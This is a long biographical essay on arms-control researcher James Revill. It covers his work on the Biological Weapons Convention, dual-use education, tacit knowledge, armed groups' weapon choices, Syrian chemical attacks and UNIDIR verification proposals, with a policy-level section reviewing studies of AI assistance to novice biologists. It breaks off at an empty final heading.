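# James Revill: a career in biological and chemical arms control, from Bradford and Sussex to UNIDIR

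## Doctoral research at Bradford and the Biological Weapons Convention

James Revill researches biological and chemical weapons and the treaties that ban them. He heads the Weapons of Mass Destruction and Space Security Programmes at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous institute in Geneva. According to his UNIDIR staff page, he earned his doctorate at the University of Bradford in England. He also held research fellowships at Bradford, at the Landau Network-Centro Volta in Italy and with the Harvard Sussex Program, which studies chemical and biological weapons policy.

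Much of Revill's work concerns the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 ("the Convention" below; many sources abbreviate it BWC or BTWC). The Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. Its members tried to add an inspection system in the 1990s, but the attempt collapsed in 2001. Revill's thesis is about what they managed to do over the next five years.

### A ban without inspectors

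The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of biological weapons. The Convention, in force since 1975, bans making or keeping them. In *The Limits of Modest Progress* (2006), John Borrie, a former arms control negotiator for New Zealand, traced the Convention's origin to the Nixon administration's conclusion that a biological arms race did not serve the United States.

Article I contains the Convention's central promise. According to the University of Bradford's lecture slides *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2024), members undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins unless the type and amount make sense for medicine, protection or another peaceful use. Whether a laboratory is violating the Convention therefore depends largely on its purpose. It may grow anthrax bacteria to make a vaccine but not to make a weapon, so finding the bacteria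 in its freezer is not enough to show whether it has committed a violation.

Members must also put the ban into their own law (Article IV). A state that suspects another can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. The Bradford slides call these provisions "substitutes for effective verification". Verification means gathering and assessing information to judge whether states comply, and no permanent body has the job of inspecting them. Borrie names the Soviet Union and South Africa as members that ran secret germ-warfare programmes despite the ban.

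Governments worked on the gap slowly. At the 1986 review conference, one of a series held about every five years to examine how the Convention is working, they agreed on confidence-building measures, which were yearly reports on high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease and similar matters. In 1991 they expanded the reports into seven forms, adding national defence work and legislation. According to the Bradford slides, too few states have submitted reports, and the quality has often been poor. The 1991 conference also commissioned a technical study of verification. In 1994 a special conference considered the results and set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding instrument.

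The group's draft protocol provided for declarations, visits to check them, and investigations of suspected violations. Borrie recalls that at one stage it ran to more than 300 pages, with thousands of brackets around wording that delegations had not yet agreed. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, issued a compromise text in March 2001, but the head of the US delegation, Donald Mahley, rejected it in July. In public the Americans objected that the protocol was too weak and put companies' commercial secrets at risk. They also wanted to keep outsiders away from their research on protection against biological attack.

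Borrie's account of who was to blame is unusual. He grants that American negotiators had helped to dilute the text that the United States then rejected as weak. But China, Cuba, India, Iran and Pakistan had resisted strong verification all along, and in principle the other countries could have continued without the United States. They stopped because many of them had misgivings about a system that left out the Americans and their large biotechnology industry.

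The review conference at the end of 2001 nearly reached an agreement anyway. On its last day John Bolton, then a US under secretary of state, demanded that it terminate the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the delegates, unable to agree, suspended the meeting for a year. When they returned in November 2002, Tóth had brokered a much smaller agreement, a programme of yearly meetings between review conferences called the intersessional process. From 2003 to 2005 members would meet in Geneva for a week each year, supported by two-week meetings of experts, to "discuss, and promote common understanding and effective action on" five topics. They covered national laws and the security of dangerous organisms in 2003, disease surveillance and the response to suspicious outbreaks or alleged attacks in 2004, and codes of conduct for scientists in 2005.

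Participants in these meetings could not negotiate a new agreement. Alexander Kelle, a political scientist at the University of Bath, pointed out in *The BWC Intersessional Process* (2011) that the mandate did not clearly define "common understanding" or "effective action".

### The thesis: cautious progress

Malcolm Dando had led a research programme at Bradford on preventing the spread of biological weapons since 1994, with Graham Pearson and Simon Whitby as his main colleagues at the Bradford Disarmament Research Centre. The centre received about $1 million in four grants from the Carnegie Corporation of New York between 2000 and 2008. From 1996 its staff took part in almost every international meeting connected with the Convention. These details come from the University of Bradford's *Improving the effectiveness of the biological weapons non-proliferation regime*, which the university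 wrote for the national assessment of British research and in which it therefore presented the centre's influence as favourably as it could. It cites a 2011 paper by Australia, Japan and Switzerland that contains more than 20 references to the centre's work. Diplomats evidently read that work, but it is harder to know whether they did anything differently because of it.

Revill received his PhD from the Department of Peace Studies in 2010. His thesis, Revill (2011), *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention 2001-2006*, audits the intersessional process. He asked what problems and weaknesses the Convention faced, how far states had come to common or converging understandings about measures to deal with them, and what effective action states had achieved by 2006.

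The second and third tests are worded like the mandate, so he was holding states to their own promises. The first is harsher because it includes problems outside the five topics on the agenda.

He grouped his answers under four dimensions of the Convention: compliance, development, institutional and research. These dimensions closely match the four "regimes" that the Bradford slides attribute to Nicholas Sims, author of an earlier book on the treaty's evolution.

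On compliance, meaning whether states keep their obligations, Revill found considerable progress in national legislation, biosafety (preventing germs from escaping a laboratory by accident) and biosecurity (preventing people from stealing or misusing them). He judged other aspects of compliance underdeveloped and deeply divisive. Borrie describes an episode that illustrates them. In 2001 the United States accused Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Syria and Sudan of violations without presenting evidence, and five years later members had still not addressed the accusations.

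The development dimension concerns Article X, under which members are to share equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology and avoid hampering one another's economic and technological growth. Revill saw much greater convergence here than before, centred on disease surveillance and detection. These are perhaps the easiest things in the field to agree on, because spotting an outbreak early helps a country whatever the cause. Changes in security and science had set back other parts of the dimension.

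The Convention had almost no organisation of its own, and the 2006 review conference agreed to create only a small Implementation Support Unit. Revill also thought there were legitimate concerns about the "quantity and quality" of the Convention's membership compared with that of other agreements.

The most pointed of Revill's four findings concerns research, which Article I does not mention. It can be hard to tell when a study crosses into prohibited activity. Revill saw some movement towards a more coherent treatment of research, but states had neglected certain scientific advances, and biodefence was "conspicuously absent" from their discussions. Biodefence was also one of the reasons the Americans had disliked the protocol, and Borrie reports that by 2006 their classified facilities were causing concern abroad. Defensive laboratories may have to handle the agents they defend against,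 so outsiders would want reassurance about their work.

Revill concluded that the Convention had made "cautious progress" and that there was insufficient evidence of "major progress towards strengthening the Convention". The four findings together seem to explain this wording. States had converged on measures that each could take on its own territory or that public health called for anyway, but they had made little progress on anything that would require one government to satisfy another about its activities.

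Other observers judged the same record differently. Kelle thought the first round had strengthened the ban because states had supplied information about their laws and practices, which helped outsiders judge their behaviour better. Jean Pascal Zanders, who had directed a Geneva civil-society group on biological weapons, replied to Kelle that he had dismissed the process in 2005 as *Beschäftigungstherapie* (occupational therapy). He had since warmed to it, mostly because of the second round of meetings from 2007, and considered it a definite success if the aim had been to keep states talking. Amelia Broodryk, of the Institute for Security Studies in Pretoria, added that the supposedly tame topics mattered most to developing countries, though few of their experts took part.

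Kelle's argument is limited because the information came from the governments themselves, on topics chosen for being manageable. A state with a secret weapons programme could still describe its new penal code truthfully. Revill's more guarded verdict fits these facts better. Showing that the process had made cheating less likely would require a different kind of evidence, which meetings of this sort could not produce.

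### Dual use and the education of scientists

While working on his thesis, Revill was also writing about the fifth topic, codes of conduct for scientists. These codes respond to the problem of dual use, in which the same research, materials or equipment can serve peaceful and hostile ends. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research*, a 2025 article on Latin America, explains that dual use is a dilemma because it is often unclear how to prevent misuse without losing the benefit. The researcher may mean no harm, but someone else may misuse the result.

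When members of the Convention discussed codes of conduct in 2005, they accepted that such codes could help and noted that countries would approach them differently. The secretariat added that codes work best when people know and understand them. In *A Hippocratic Oath for life scientists*, published in *EMBO Reports*, Revill and Dando (2006) argued that an oath modelled on the one doctors take, though not enforced by inspectors, could help educate researchers about the dangers of dual-use work.

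Two years later, in *Life scientists and the need for a culture of responsibility*, Revill and Dando (2008) agreed with the scientific community that life scientists needed more education about biological weapons, but also asked what should come after it. They drew a comparison with the Cold War movement against nuclear weapons, in which networks of scientists had contributed "much more than just education".

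The University of Bradford's *The New Inter-Sessional Process of the BTWC 2007–2010* (2024), another set of lecture slides, draws on this article to list tasks that life scientists could take on, grouped under the same four dimensions as the thesis. Scientists could identify where technology can be transferred safely and legally, and support the national laws that Article IV requires. They could help draw the line between permitted and prohibited research, flag work that worries them, and sit on committees that review projects before they start. They could also contribute to the intersessional meetings.

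The nuclear comparison is suggestive, but it may overstate how engaged life scientists are. Some of the physicists who campaigned against the bomb had helped build it, whereas most biologists have never had any contact with a weapons programme and have no particular reason to think the subject concerns them.

Revill and Giulio Mancini of the Landau Network-Centro Volta, a research body in Como, surveyed European universities to find out how much teaching they offered on biosecurity and dual use, and what people there thought of it. They published the survey as Mancini and Revill (2008), *Fostering the Biosecurity Norm*, which states that the project also aimed to work out how such teaching could be effective and last. Dando and the physicist Maurizio Martellini directed the project, and Mancini and Revill thanked the US Civilian Research and Development Foundation for supporting it.

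The work soon spread beyond Europe. Revill, Mancini, Masamichi Minehata and N. Shinomiya presented surveys from Europe and Japan at a workshop in Warsaw in November 2009, and Revill also wrote a case study of Britain that year. Both are in the publication list on the University of Sussex's *James Revill* page. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, an article on dual use and synthetic biology, cites research which found that practising life scientists in countries including the United States, Argentina, Kenya and Ukraine knew little about the dual-use risks of their work or about the Convention.

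In response, Bradford, the Landau Network and Japan's National Defence Medical College put 20 lectures online in 2009, free for anyone to use. In 2010 they added a 12-week online course for people who would go on to teach the subject. By the time Bradford made its submission to the research assessment, 75 scientists from 14 countries had taken the course. One of them, Zabta Khan Shinwari, reported that the material had helped a lot with a graduate course on dual use in Pakistan.

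Shinwari and Mancini were among Revill's six co-authors on a 2012 article in *Medicine, Conflict and Survival* about lessons from teaching dual use in Austria, Italy, Pakistan and Sweden. Revill had earlier written about Pakistan with Shaun Gregory, on the military's role in holding the country together, and with Dando, on the country's approach to the ban on biological weapons.

Revill described common problems with such teaching in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BWC) & Education for Peace*, a set of slides from his later years at Sussex. Academics see the subject as irrelevant ("this is not my cup of tea"), and their priorities and ideas of what counts as evidence differ from those of security people. Some resent the suggestion that they need educating, or fear for the freedom of research. It can also be hard to find the right person in a university to take responsibility.

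Member states kept endorsing the idea. In 2008 they noted that formal requirements for courses, possibly with mandatory parts, could help raise awareness. In 2011 they agreed to review relevant science every year and singled out education as part of that review.

*Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, a Swiss study from 2018, drew on discussions with more than 40 academic life scientists. Awareness of the potential for misuse was still limited, except among those who worked with dangerous pathogens or in synthetic biology. Only one institute reportedly had guidelines for responsible behaviour that went beyond the standard safety and ethics rules. Most participants accepted a responsibility to society beyond what the law requires, but they were sceptical of formal controls, including codes of conduct. They suggested instead a one-sentence commitment comparable to the Hippocratic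 Oath, which is close to the idea Revill and Dando had started with twelve years earlier.

The sample is small and provides no evidence about people who had taken a course. Evidence of the courses' effects is thin in any case. Counting courses, or the people who finish them, shows that teaching took place but not that anybody later redesigned an experiment or reported a colleague, and misuse that never happened can't be counted. Revill was aware of the difficulty and wrote a book chapter in 2010 on measuring how well this kind of education works.

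Education can plausibly reach researchers who have never thought about misuse and give institutions people who can judge a risky proposal. It can do much less about someone who already means harm, and less still about a government. Scientists in a secret state programme may know what they are making, and the Soviet programme continued for years under a treaty that the Soviet Union had helped to launch.

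Codes of conduct were still under discussion long after the 2005 meetings. In *Towards an Aspirational (Ethical) Code under the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2021), Dando, Novossiolova and colleagues discussed a proposal by China and Pakistan for such a code and found it unclear how states would take it forward. Dando continued to support codes and education, and in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination* (2024), he and Whitby returned to the case for an inspection protocol.

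## Research at Sussex on weapons know-how, Syria and armed groups

Revill moved to the University of Sussex in 2010, the year he received his doctorate, as a Research Fellow with the Harvard Sussex Program, part of the university's Science Policy Research Unit. He held the post until 2017, according to his profile on The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. His thesis had been about what governments could agree on, but at Sussex he spent more of his time on the people who might make or use the weapons and what they would need to know.

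### The Harvard Sussex Program

Julian Perry Robinson of Sussex and Matthew Meselson of Harvard founded the programme in 1990 to apply scholarship to policy on chemical and biological weapons. The University of Sussex's *Countering the Spread of Chemical and Biological Weapons* describes its work, though Sussex had the same incentive to flatter as Bradford had in its submission to the national research assessment. The staff kept what may be the world's largest open archive on the subject, and a database of 15,000 events since 1987. They also wrote long guides for diplomats. A US State Department official called the 2011 guide "a survival guide for delegates". Revill helped write the 2013 guide to the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons.

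In some of its best-known research, the programme examined a 1981 accusation by the US government that Soviet-backed Laotian and Vietnamese forces had attacked Hmong villagers with toxins that fell as "yellow rain". The programme's researchers showed that the yellow rain was bee droppings. The US government still maintains its accusation, but most other governments and experts accept the researchers' explanation, and the case has become a standard example of how an investigation of alleged use of such weapons can go wrong.

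Caitríona McLeish, who had been at Sussex since 2002 and became the programme's co-director, was Revill's most frequent co-author there. They wrote about Syria, compliance and how the Convention's members review new science. Catherine Jefferson had worked for the programme in 2009 and 2010 and was at King's College London when her main paper with Revill came out. Brett Edwards wrote with him about dual use, synthetic biology and acid attacks. His co-authors on Syria also included Alexander Ghionis and Robinson, by then an emeritus professor.

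### What written instructions leave out

Revill was fairly worried about advances in biology when he arrived at Sussex. In an essay for the British Pugwash Group, part of an international movement of scientists concerned with weapons, Minehata and Revill (2010) described a paradox. The life sciences were becoming more important for dealing with the causes of insecurity, but their combined advances could also produce "more effective tools of warfare and terrorism".

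His best-known work from Sussex, on tacit knowledge, is more sceptical. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and contact with experts and that written instructions do not fully convey. For example, an experienced biologist can often see that a dish of cells is unhealthy without being able to say exactly how. Revill took a discussion paper on the subject to a Pugwash workshop in Geneva in 2012, and the finished article was *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime* (Revill and Jefferson, 2014).

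Revill and Jefferson write that bioterrorism had become prominent in security debates partly because people believed that the life sciences were growing more powerful and spreading to new places. They argue that this belief often leaves out tacit knowledge, which weapons programmes have depended on but which people understand poorly and define in different ways. They concede that new technology, especially information and communications technology, has partly eroded tacit knowledge. They conclude that analysts who ignore it will misunderstand the difficulties of making biological weapons and get a distorted picture of the threat.

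Much depends on how far the erosion has gone, and here it helps to break the idea up. Revill and Jefferson adapted a classification by the sociologist Harry Collins, which Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, explain in some detail:

- Weak tacit knowledge could be written down, but nobody has done it, whether from inability, unwillingness or impracticality.
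- Somatic tacit knowledge covers "things that our bodies can do" and that another person can learn only by doing them.
- Communal tacit knowledge develops when experts from different disciplines work together, so no one member of the team has all of it.

The internet presumably spreads the weak kind of tacit knowledge fastest, because someone only has to write it down. A video can help with a hand movement, but it is much harder to see how text or video could replace a team.

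The historical evidence comes mainly from weapons programmes that struggled. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel had studied the American and Soviet programmes and found important barriers unrelated to materials or documents. The other standard case is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in Tokyo in 1995 but failed repeatedly with biological weapons. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* cites a study of the cult suggesting that biology demands more hands-on knowledge than chemistry. Not everyone accepts that contrast, and Collins thinks tacit knowledge matters even for a bread machine that comes with instructions.

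The cases are few and hard to generalise from. A cult can fail for many reasons, including bad management. The state programmes were meant to produce weapons that armies could rely on, a far higher standard than a terrorist needs to meet.

A serious objection at the time was that synthetic biology, which aims to make living things easier to engineer, might remove the need for skill altogether. In 2009 Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye called the field a "sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". Jefferson and colleagues replied with an analogy from a workshop they had held. Aircraft consist of standard, well-understood parts, but members of the public still can't build an airliner. They also pointed to iGEM, a competition in which student teams engineer organisms with a lot of help from senior staff. One team member had hoped to learn laboratory work but gave up after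 a few weeks because there was no time to learn the basics. These are good observations of synthetic biology around 2010, but they are evidence only about the tools of that period.

If the argument is right, governments should assess people and organisations as well as materials and published data, and skilled insiders become more important. The FBI concluded that a US biodefence researcher, Bruce Ivins, had carried out the anthrax letter attacks of 2001, and Revill later called that case "an exception that proves the rule". He therefore recommended in *Past as Prologue?* (2017) that governments make scientists with relevant skills more aware of dual-use risks. This focus on skilled scientists gives the Bradford work on education a stronger rationale, since a weapons programme would need their help.

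### Testing the argument against AI

AI chatbots are a harder test for Revill and Jefferson's argument than the internet of 2014 was, because a beginner can describe a problem to them and get an answer. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reports that by early 2025 one OpenAI model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That result did not establish whether such a model could get a beginner through real laboratory work.

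Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public experiment on whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks on harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. Half could use the internet, and the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. But the AI group got further on nearly every intermediate step, and a pooled estimate put its success on a typical task at about 1.4 times that of the internet group, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

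The video site did better than the text-based adviser, which appears to support Revill and Jefferson's argument about somatic knowledge. But so few people finished that the experiment had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A less noticed result also counts against their argument. The organisers had expected growing human cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it with no mentor and no AI.

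SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND later reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the models had often given wrong advice on a design step that needed only a computer. The original analysis of one task implied that 56 people in the AI group had completed that step and that 12 of them then succeeded at the bench. The reanalysis found that only 29 had started with a workable design, which raises the success rate at the bench from about 21% to as much as 41%. People who chose the right design may also have been more capable, so 41% is probably too high for the group as a whole. Still, some of what had looked like poor lab technique was the result of bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make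 several of those mistakes.

AI made a much larger difference on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on written, coding and similar problems. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The review also describes experiments in which an AI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then carried out a routine procedure correctly. Such a robot does some of the work that used to require somatic knowledge.

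The most direct criticism comes from Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also from SecureBio. They use the same three kinds of tacit knowledge but think it more useful to ask how long each skill takes to learn. Basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision or weeks without, while learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier but argue that some dangerous outcomes would not require it, so a government that relies on attackers' inexperience is taking a risk.

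However, *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tested AI models on real laboratory procedures, found them comparatively weak at tasks that call for tacit knowledge or a sense of what an expert would try first. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* restates the case for tacit knowledge and adds that a weapons programme has to join many stages into a working whole. The 2025 experiment did not test this, because its participants worked alone on separate tasks in a fully equipped laboratory that somebody else had set up.

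Revill and Jefferson's phrase "partial erosion" now looks too mild for weak tacit knowledge, because a model can often write out what experts never got round to writing down. Somatic tacit knowledge was probably never as high a barrier to basic work as people assumed. Their argument is strongest on communal knowledge, where there is least new evidence either way. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* seem to hold a similar view. They thought that if a future experiment showed a fivefold gain from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. That is a lot of extra risk, but the increase is smaller than the gain, which suggests that they expect other obstacles to remain.

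### Why most armed groups choose other weapons

Several of Revill's Sussex publications are about the desire for weapons rather than the ability to make them. One is Ilchmann and Revill's *Chemical and biological weapons in the 'new wars'* (2014), whose title refers to recent conflicts in which militias and insurgents do much of the fighting. Ilchmann and Revill started from the taboo on poison and disease, which is old and exists in many cultures. Treaties such as the Geneva Protocol write the taboo into law, but they stressed that it is a social fact and that people who flout it can weaken it.

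Revill's 2016 book, *Improvised explosive devices: the paradigmatic weapon of new wars*, is about the homemade bombs that armed groups use. *Past as Prologue?* examines why groups in Europe might adopt chemical or biological weapons, with homemade bombs as the main comparison. These bombs have mostly been improved in small steps, with local materials, and any more exotic weapon has to compete with them.

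For *Past as Prologue?* Revill drew on Everett Rogers's work on how peaceful inventions spread, and sorted the influences on a group's decision about using chemical or biological weapons into six clusters. The first is relative advantage. These weapons can frighten people, attract the media or damage an economy as well as kill. But bombs and guns are usually cheaper and more dependable, and a group that uses poison may disgust its own supporters. The second is complexity, which brings back the argument about tacit knowledge, that "data is not information, and information is not knowledge". The third is ideology, since some movements find such weapons easier to justify than others do.

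In the fourth cluster, organisation, Revill noted that many recent plots in Europe involved individuals guided over the internet by a distant handler. He thought this arrangement unsuited to sophisticated weapons, which need a team, suppliers and a chain of command. An AI adviser could supply some of the missing expertise, but it would not give a lone attacker a supply chain.

The fifth is visibility, or fashion. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, reportedly wrote that the group noticed these weapons only after its enemies kept saying how cheaply they could be made. The television series *Breaking Bad* apparently inspired a number of small poison plots. The last is the environment in which a group operates. Aum Shinrikyo had the money, time and privacy to attempt at least ten chemical and ten biological attacks. A group in Europe would struggle to find as much room to operate.

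Revill concluded that weapons with "gigantic effect" would probably stay out of reach in the short term, but that small groups with some expertise could already mount crude chemical attacks, which he called "scruffy". He wanted public health services to prepare for the whole range of attacks, not only catastrophic ones.

The framework is sensible and works well enough as a checklist against careless prediction, but it is loose. Revill says that the six clusters overlap, and he gives them no weights, so almost any outcome would fit them afterwards. He also acknowledges that the record of past cases is incomplete and includes natural outbreaks that people mistook for attacks or deliberately passed off as attacks.

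"'We're doomed!'", a 2017 book chapter by Mancini and Revill, also criticises lazy prediction. The University of Sussex lists it as a critical look at how people frame the risk from chemical and biological weapons. *Past as Prologue?* opens with Bill Gates warning that the next epidemic might begin on a terrorist's computer screen. Revill accepted that there were reasonable grounds for concern, but he objected to apocalyptic talk that ignores why groups choose particular weapons. Focusing on mass destruction can draw money away from defences against smaller attacks. And if al-Zawahiri's remark is genuine, prominent warnings can give people the idea of using such weapons, though governments still have to discuss the danger to prepare for it.

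### Rival accounts of the attacks in Syria

Chemical weapons were by then in regular use in Syria. In the early hours of 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, and killed hundreds of people. New Lines Magazine's *The 'Echo Chamber' of Syrian Chemical Weapons Conspiracy Theorists* calls it the deadliest chemical attack since the 1980s. The government blamed the rebels, but according to TIMEP (2024), a Washington institute that studies the Middle East, the evidence pointed overwhelmingly to the government. Russia helped spread stories that cast doubt on this, though Al-Bab's *Denying the obvious* observes that Russia never seriously tried to put together a coherent defence.

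Revill wrote about Syria in *The Guardian* that year, under a headline calling for "evidence-based, international justice". In March 2016 the Harvard Sussex Program and Cranfield University held a workshop at Sussex on how to collect data about alleged and actual chemical attacks in Syria. Revill wrote it up with McLeish, Ghionis, Edwards and Steve Johnson. In a discussion paper the same year, McLeish, Revill and Robinson considered what Syria might mean for the treaties on chemical weapons. Another 2016 discussion paper, "Ghouta narratives", by Revill, Ghionis, McLeish and Johnson, critically assessed the competing stories about chemical weapons in Syria.

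The programme had learned from yellow rain not to believe an accusation merely because a powerful government makes it. Robinson liked to point out that people have used such charges for centuries "to vilify enemies and to calumniate rivals". This scepticism had to be applied carefully to Ghouta, because the accusation was well founded and presenting the accounts merely as rival narratives could help the side with the weaker evidence.

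In *Past as Prologue?*, Revill presented the claims about chemical attacks in Syria separately and noted how firm each one was. A Syrian-American medical charity had reported treating victims of at least 161 attacks, a figure he considered difficult to verify. Investigators from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had confirmed far fewer. They attributed most of those to the Syrian armed forces and at least one to Islamic State. French intelligence listed five "proven" uses of sarin by the government, and 22 cases where it had only a "strong presumption" that the government had used chlorine.

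Chlorine has many ordinary industrial uses, so it also illustrates a problem that Revill raised at a conference in Atlanta in March 2016. In *Fraying at the seams?*, Revill (2016) argued that the treaties define chemical and biological weapons well in general but leave ambiguities at the edges, which could slowly erode the shared understanding of what counts as such a weapon. In 2015, he, Edwards and Valentina Cartei had looked at a domestic version of the same question, arguing that acid attacks were a matter for chemical weapons control.

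Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, under a deal the United States negotiated through Russian mediation, and said it had destroyed its critical equipment and facilities. But chemical attacks continued, and in 2017 a nerve agent killed more than 70 people at Khan Sheikhoun. Ilchmann and Revill had warned that the taboo against chemical weapons could weaken in wars involving many militias, but in Syria the government did most of the damage to it.

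## The move to UNIDIR and his work on compliance and verification

Revill worked for UNIDIR as a consultant during his doctorate, well before he joined its staff. In 2013, while at Sussex, he wrote the institute's study of peer review under the Convention. UNIDIR depends on voluntary contributions; Norway, for example, supported Revill's 2022 report on verification. The institute can research a problem and bring diplomats together to discuss it, but it has no power to negotiate or inspect anything.

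### Posts and programmes

Revill moved to Geneva sometime between 2017 and 2019. Sussex still listed a paper he published in August 2017 under the Harvard Sussex Program, and by 2019 an author note in a UNIDIR report described him as a Researcher responsible for the institute's work on compliance and enforcement. By June 2022 he was Lead of the Weapons of Mass Destruction and Other Strategic Weapons Programme, and by the spring of 2024 Head of the WMD and Space Security Programmes.

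The two programmes are still separate, and UNIDIR's *Our people* lists Revill as head of both. The weapons programme covers nuclear arms as well as chemical and biological ones. Its staff study options for verification and the control of dual-use research, encourage dialogue between nuclear powers, and look for ways to reduce the risk of nuclear war. They also maintain a database of national laws that implement the Convention. UNIDIR's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* names 21 people, including Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, and Revill's former co-author Alexander Ghionis. The senior fellows include Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and Beatrice Fihn, who led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons.

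Five of the 21, including Revill, also work for Space Security. UNIDIR's space work includes a conference, an online portal, a lexicon of terms and a research fellowship. Revill's staff page lists biological and chemical weapons, verification and homemade bombs among his areas of expertise, but not space or nuclear weapons. In those two fields he is presumably more a manager than a researcher.

### Two words that people confuse

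Arguments about strengthening the Convention often go wrong because people mean different things by "compliance" and "verification". Revill tried to define both words in a report with John Borrie and Richard Lennane, two veterans of the failed protocol talks. Lennane, a former Australian diplomat, had run the Convention's small support unit.

*Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) defines compliance as meeting all of the Convention's obligations. These include prohibitions, such as the ban on stockpiling, and requirements to act, such as passing a law or cooperating on peaceful biology. A country that has no weapons but has never made them illegal is therefore not fully compliant. The paper uses Lennane's 2011 definition of verification as a "structured and systematic means" of giving states more assurance that others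 are complying, and of investigating promptly and impartially when one appears not to be.

They also distinguish checking an alleged attack from checking an alleged weapons programme. Investigating an attack can be much like investigating a natural outbreak. The UN Secretary-General already has a mechanism for investigating alleged attacks, separate from the Convention, but there is no equivalent for a laboratory that a state suspects of making weapons.

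### From peer review to "muddling through"

Revill's 2013 study examined peer review, a modest way to build confidence. A state voluntarily shows foreign experts how it carries out the Convention, and they comment on what they see. France had proposed the idea in 2011. Peer review suits the obligations that require action, because visitors can read a law or ask who licenses a laboratory. It is much weaker on the prohibitions, because the host decides what to show.

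Four years later, in *Compliance revisited*, Revill (2017) made the general case for small steps. He wrote that the yearly meetings had started well but had produced "diminishing returns" for the past five years, and that diplomats had largely neglected compliance. Some obligations were ambiguous, science was changing, and some states lacked the resources to do what they had promised. Many governments insisted that only a legally binding verification protocol could strengthen the Convention. Revill replied that such a protocol was not politically feasible for the foreseeable future and not necessarily the only way. States could make balanced improvements to several parts of the system together, and so prepare for bigger changes if the politics changed.

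The theory behind this approach appears in the title of his 2018 article, "'Muddling through' in the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention". The phrase comes from the American political scientist Charles Lindblom. In 1959 he described the textbook method of making policy, in which officials settle the goals, list every option, work out the consequences and choose the best. Hardly anyone can do this for a complicated problem, so officials instead compare a few options that differ slightly from what they already do, try one, see what happens and adjust. People can also agree on a step while disagreeing about why they want it.

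That last point fits the Convention well. Its members decide by consensus, and a developing country may want better disease laboratories for its hospitals while a richer one wants them for detecting attacks. But Lindblom's method also depends on noticing mistakes, which is harder under the Convention than in transport policy, where failures cause visible traffic jams. It may be decades before anyone finds out that a small reform of the Convention has failed to deter a secret weapons programme.

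In 2019 Revill, Borrie, Podvig and Jennifer Hart drew lessons from across the treaties on weapons of mass destruction. Filippa Lentzos wrote a companion paper, UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), and Revill and his co-authors later quoted its point that biology "defies material accountancy-type verification methodologies". Nuclear inspectors can measure the uranium at a plant and compare it with the records, but bacteria multiply, so an inspector who finds a tiny permitted amount one day learns little about how much there will be the next. Ralf Trapp, writing in the same series, drew on the chemical weapons investigations in Syria to warn that, because the investigating bodies were improvised, OPCW staff could have to defend their methods against governments with a strong interest in the case.

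### The 2022 package

By 2022 Revill had turned the general argument into a fairly detailed programme. He and his colleagues proposed that states repeat VEREX, the technical study they had commissioned in 1991, in which experts assessed 21 possible verification measures. The tools had improved a great deal since then. The best commercial satellite images showed details of 5 to 10 metres in the early 1990s and show details of 30 centimetres now. Genetic sequencing can identify the microbes in a sample without the analyst having to guess in advance what is there. Online databases show who is publishing what and who is shipping equipment to whom.

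Suspicious plants have also become harder to recognise, because factories that grow cells in disposable tanks can switch quickly between products. The Convention's definition of a weapon depends on intent, which no instrument measures. Revill and colleagues compared detection results to pieces of a jigsaw puzzle that might never show the whole picture. They wanted the new study, "VEREX 2.0", to cover small covert attacks, individual groups and suspicious outbreaks as well as state arsenals.

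They also wanted clear procedures for making and answering accusations, because instruments are of little use without agreement on when to use them. Finally, they wanted a "compliance ecosystem", with more staff than the three then in the support unit, better confidence-building measures, closer contact with industry and scientists, and more help for developing countries under Article X. This help was partly a trade for progress on verification. In the 1990s negotiators had generally accepted that such progress should come with progress on sharing technology, and Revill and his colleagues expected the same to apply again.

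### What states want, and what it would cost

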